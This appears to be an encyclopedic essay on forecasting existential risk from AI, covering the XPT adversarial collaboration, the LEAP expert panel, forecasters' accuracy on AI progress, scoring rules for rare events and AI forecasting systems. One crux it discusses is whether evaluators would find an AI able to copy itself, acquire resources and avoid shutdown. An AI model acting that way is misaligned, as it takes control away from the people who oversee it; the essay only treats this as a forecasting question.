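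The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls with members of the other side. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

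Much of the work went into finding "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts. For each, participants gave the probability of the event, $C$, and the probability of an existential catastrophe, $U$, if the event happened. Their estimate if it didn't happen then follows from:

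$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By the formula, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09% if there were no such finding. A typical sceptic therefore expected to hold almost the same view in 2030 as in 2023.

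For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The change is small partly because someone who starts at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might move them much further.

The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which take up a lot of public debate about AI, mattered little to either side's estimate.

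Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The cruxes showed that differences in what people expected by 2030 explained little of it. The researchers also found moderate evidence against low engagement and misunderstanding as explanations, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views left out that group's first argument, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

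Different long-run expectations explained the disagreement better. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These figures are close partly because the question covered a much broader list of outcomes, including human well-being falling very low. Even so, many of the sceptics expected serious danger from AI eventually, but much later than the concerned group did.

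The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the summary replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, so this willingness needn't reflect a difference in temperament. Another thought that when an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. But the organisers chose the sceptics partly for their low estimates, which weakens this point.

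### The wider panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to follow a larger group over time. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, although selection bias remains a problem for expert surveys generally.

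LEAP's experts come from a wider range of jobs than the XPT's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest, so a single expert median leaves out substantial disagreement.

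In May and June 2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2100 figure is between the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and the XPT AI experts' 12%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly before 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even the 10% estimate is slightly lower than what the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022.

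The institute's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two groups has closed. In the same summary, superforecasters gave a higher median probability than experts (70% versus 62%) to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050.

Superforecasters also expected slightly faster progress than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

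| Median forecast, April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |

For this survey, general AI meant a commercial system that beats a top-10% professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates in the first row assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought about 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' 50% chance of general AI by 2050 falls to about 40% (80% × 50%). The question also asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that general AI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of the panel's opinion.

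Superforecasters seem to expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2022. In the XPT's closing survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to fully replace human labour, or change the world as much, would exist by 2070. But that definition is harder to meet than LEAP's, which leaves out physical work, and the two surveys may not have included the same people. Even if superforecasters now expect such AI sooner, they might still disagree with experts about extinction risk. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1% even when they assumed that such AI would exist by 2070.

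Comparing the risk estimates is just as difficult. The XPT's AI experts included many people with ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's include dozens of economists. XPT participants debated for months and earned rewards for predicting one another's answers, whereas LEAP is a recurring survey. The world also changed between 2022 and 2026, and an estimate for 2030 covered eight years in the XPT but less than five in LEAP's 2026 survey. The drop in the experts' median estimate of catastrophe risk, from 12% to 5%, therefore doesn't show that any expert became less worried.

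Comparisons within LEAP are safer, because the institute can ask the same people again. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated, on a ten-point scale, how much they expected AI to affect society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half.

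## Whether a forecasting record shows whom to trust on AI

Tetlock's work suggests a way to choose between the experts' estimates of AI risk and the superforecasters' much lower ones:

1. Experts are overconfident in their own field. In the 2005 study, specialists expected too much change and overrated rare events.
2. Superforecasters have measured records of accuracy, and most AI experts don't.
3. So the superforecasters' lower estimates deserve more weight.

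Hadshar's more cautious version of the argument holds only if forecasters with good reciprocal scores also tend to be accurate at long range. Some condition like this is necessary because superforecasters earned their records by forecasting other subjects over much shorter periods.

Sempere (2023) writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are imperfectly suited to long-term questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, thinks superforecasters have a worse record on AI itself than experts do. Other critics doubt that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is good enough to use.

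### Accuracy on AI so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring about the same as the bottom 3% of participants.

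Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Tetlock's experts had also failed to beat such simple rules decades earlier. The questions somewhat favored the rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

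The two groups did differ on AI. The institute looked at four results and at the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
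| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected less progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The same advances in language models produced all four. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' forecasts made it only between two and four times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. If the four results were independent, that factor would be about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

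Domain experts also expected more progress on climate technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts in that area less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. A group with no special knowledge of AI or hydrogen that expected all technology to advance quickly would have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on hydrogen.

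The LEAP panel's early forecasts about AI were mostly too low as well. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI systems reached 94% by September. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it could do so by April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they were earning $100 billion a year by July.

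On a test of hard programming problems, the median LEAP expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that this was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but it still came five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

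Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. The phrase "almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's forecasts were about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

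Still, experts have mostly erred on AI capabilities by expecting too little change, whereas Tetlock found in 2005 that experts tended to expect too much. Superforecasters have expected even less change on AI than experts have.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This fits the XPT sceptics' view that the world usually changes slowly. A forecaster can be badly wrong about AI's test scores but right about how long AI takes to change everything else, and an estimate of extinction risk depends on both.

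### The Millennium Prize question

The biggest misses were in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the experts' figure for 2030 at 20%.

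On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

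The LEAP experts' 20% implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026 if it is spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030. Superforecasters were no closer to the outcome, even with much less time to go. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

Working in AI didn't help much either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. One event with a 5% chance wouldn't prove much by itself, but this one came after several years of misses in the same direction, so it's a good reason to distrust both groups when they expect AI capabilities to advance slowly.

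### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

A poor record on benchmarks would be a reason to ignore the superforecasters' risk estimates if people who forecast benchmarks badly also forecast catastrophe badly. The XPT offers a rough check, because the same people answered both kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute divided them into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

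This weakens the argument for deferring to superforecasters, especially Hadshar's version. Participants with low estimates of risk tended to be better at predicting other participants, but not at predicting real events. It doesn't support the experts either, since their better forecasts of AI progress are no evidence that 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than 0.38%. The check is also weak, because with only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who looks accurate and could hide a real link between accuracy and estimates of risk.

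More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

Even within AI, skill at forecasting one area may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast that many people admire for its accuracy. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more and more to how AI turns out, which would make a good record on AI capabilities less useful.

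### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

It's also unclear whether anyone can forecast that far ahead. Tetlock's 2005 book included hardly any forecasts longer than five years, and in the 2024 paper, Tetlock and colleagues say the original study had no data on whether longer forecasts are futile. People often repeat Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 statement that experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out" as if nothing beyond five years were predictable, but a review of long-range forecasting by Open Philanthropy found that the decline in the 2005 data was smaller than the phrase suggests.

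That paper supplies some. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders, including secession. The last answers came due in 2022:

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
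| Number of specialists | 4 of 13 in 1988, 11 of 34 in 1997 | 9 of 34 |
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |

Specialists clearly did better than the other forecasters on proliferation, where they also beat the base rate. They did slightly worse on borders, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Almost all of their advantage on proliferation came from discrimination, which was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for the others. Both groups were well calibrated.

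When specialists put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the specialists to exaggerate the danger more than others did, since this would make their work seem more important. People often suspect AI safety researchers of the same bias, and this result is some evidence against assuming they have it.

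It isn't much evidence, though, because the whole result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which led them to answer zero 65% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

The results show that whether specialists improve long-range forecasts depends on the subject. AI risk has something in common with both nuclear proliferation and border changes. Building a nuclear weapon takes known materials and technical steps that a specialist can follow, much as AI researchers follow computing power and training methods. Border changes depend on wars, leaders and public moods, which will also affect how governments respond to dangerous AI.

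### Scoring events that have never happened

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to put probabilities on existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argue that these estimates present speculation as measurement. Their objection covers forecasts of rare, unique or distant events, except in purely physical systems. The exception makes sense because astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate where it will go. Nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do, or a set of past cases to count.

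The XPT's median superforecaster gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 97%. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. It would take more than a hundred separate worlds, all surviving, to favour them by 20 to 1.

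A single event short of extinction can reverse the rankings. In 1997, proliferation specialists in a study by Tetlock and colleagues put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. The researchers calculate that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' Brier score (lower is better) over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Similarly, whoever gives the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe will have the best score every year until one happens.

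Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule for cataclysms:

$$\text{log score} = -\ln p$$

Brier and log scores both depend on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the AI experts put it at 0.35%. If one happened, their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.9998 and 0.993, but their log scores would be 9.2 and 5.7. The log score gives forecasters a reason not to round a small risk down to zero, but it can't distinguish the two groups unless a catastrophe happens.

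Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities make people accountable, because anyone can check who keeps being right about AI progress. She adds that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and other ways of thinking about policy. She is right about AI progress, since without numerical forecasts nobody would know how badly superforecasters had underestimated it. Her reply is weaker on extinction, because the XPT found no link between accuracy about the near future and any particular view of the long-run risk.

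But a government that refuses to put a number on a risk still assumes something about how likely it is, even if it does nothing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This makes the forecasters' task easier, though planners still have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on.

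### AI forecasters

By 2026, AI systems could forecast ordinary questions about as well as superforecasters. The evidence comes partly from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

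Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' answers dated from July 2024, so improving AI systems were competing with a fixed human score. Those superforecasters had also worked largely alone and updated little, which isn't how they normally forecast. Good Judgment thought many of the questions were too easy to answer from a database, and suspected some systems of copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices researchers had shown it. *The copier line* found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price.

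Newer contests against live opponents give a similar result, though the complaint about old human scores was fair. Wilson (2026) compares the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals from Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, well within chance, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. Neither contest included a team of superforecasters working as Good Judgment recommends, so the company may still be right that its best teams are ahead.

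This disagreement hardly matters for AI risk. Even if an AI system matches superforecasters on questions about the next few months, its record is no better evidence than theirs that its estimates for 2100 are any good. It may also make the same mistakes about AI itself. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated its progress every year.

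When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Much of the argument about AI risk concerns such questions, for example how likely extinction is if AI can replace all human labour by 2070.

The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Real catastrophes don't allow repeated trials, but the game results will only be relevant to them if skill at forecasting a game carries over to the real world.
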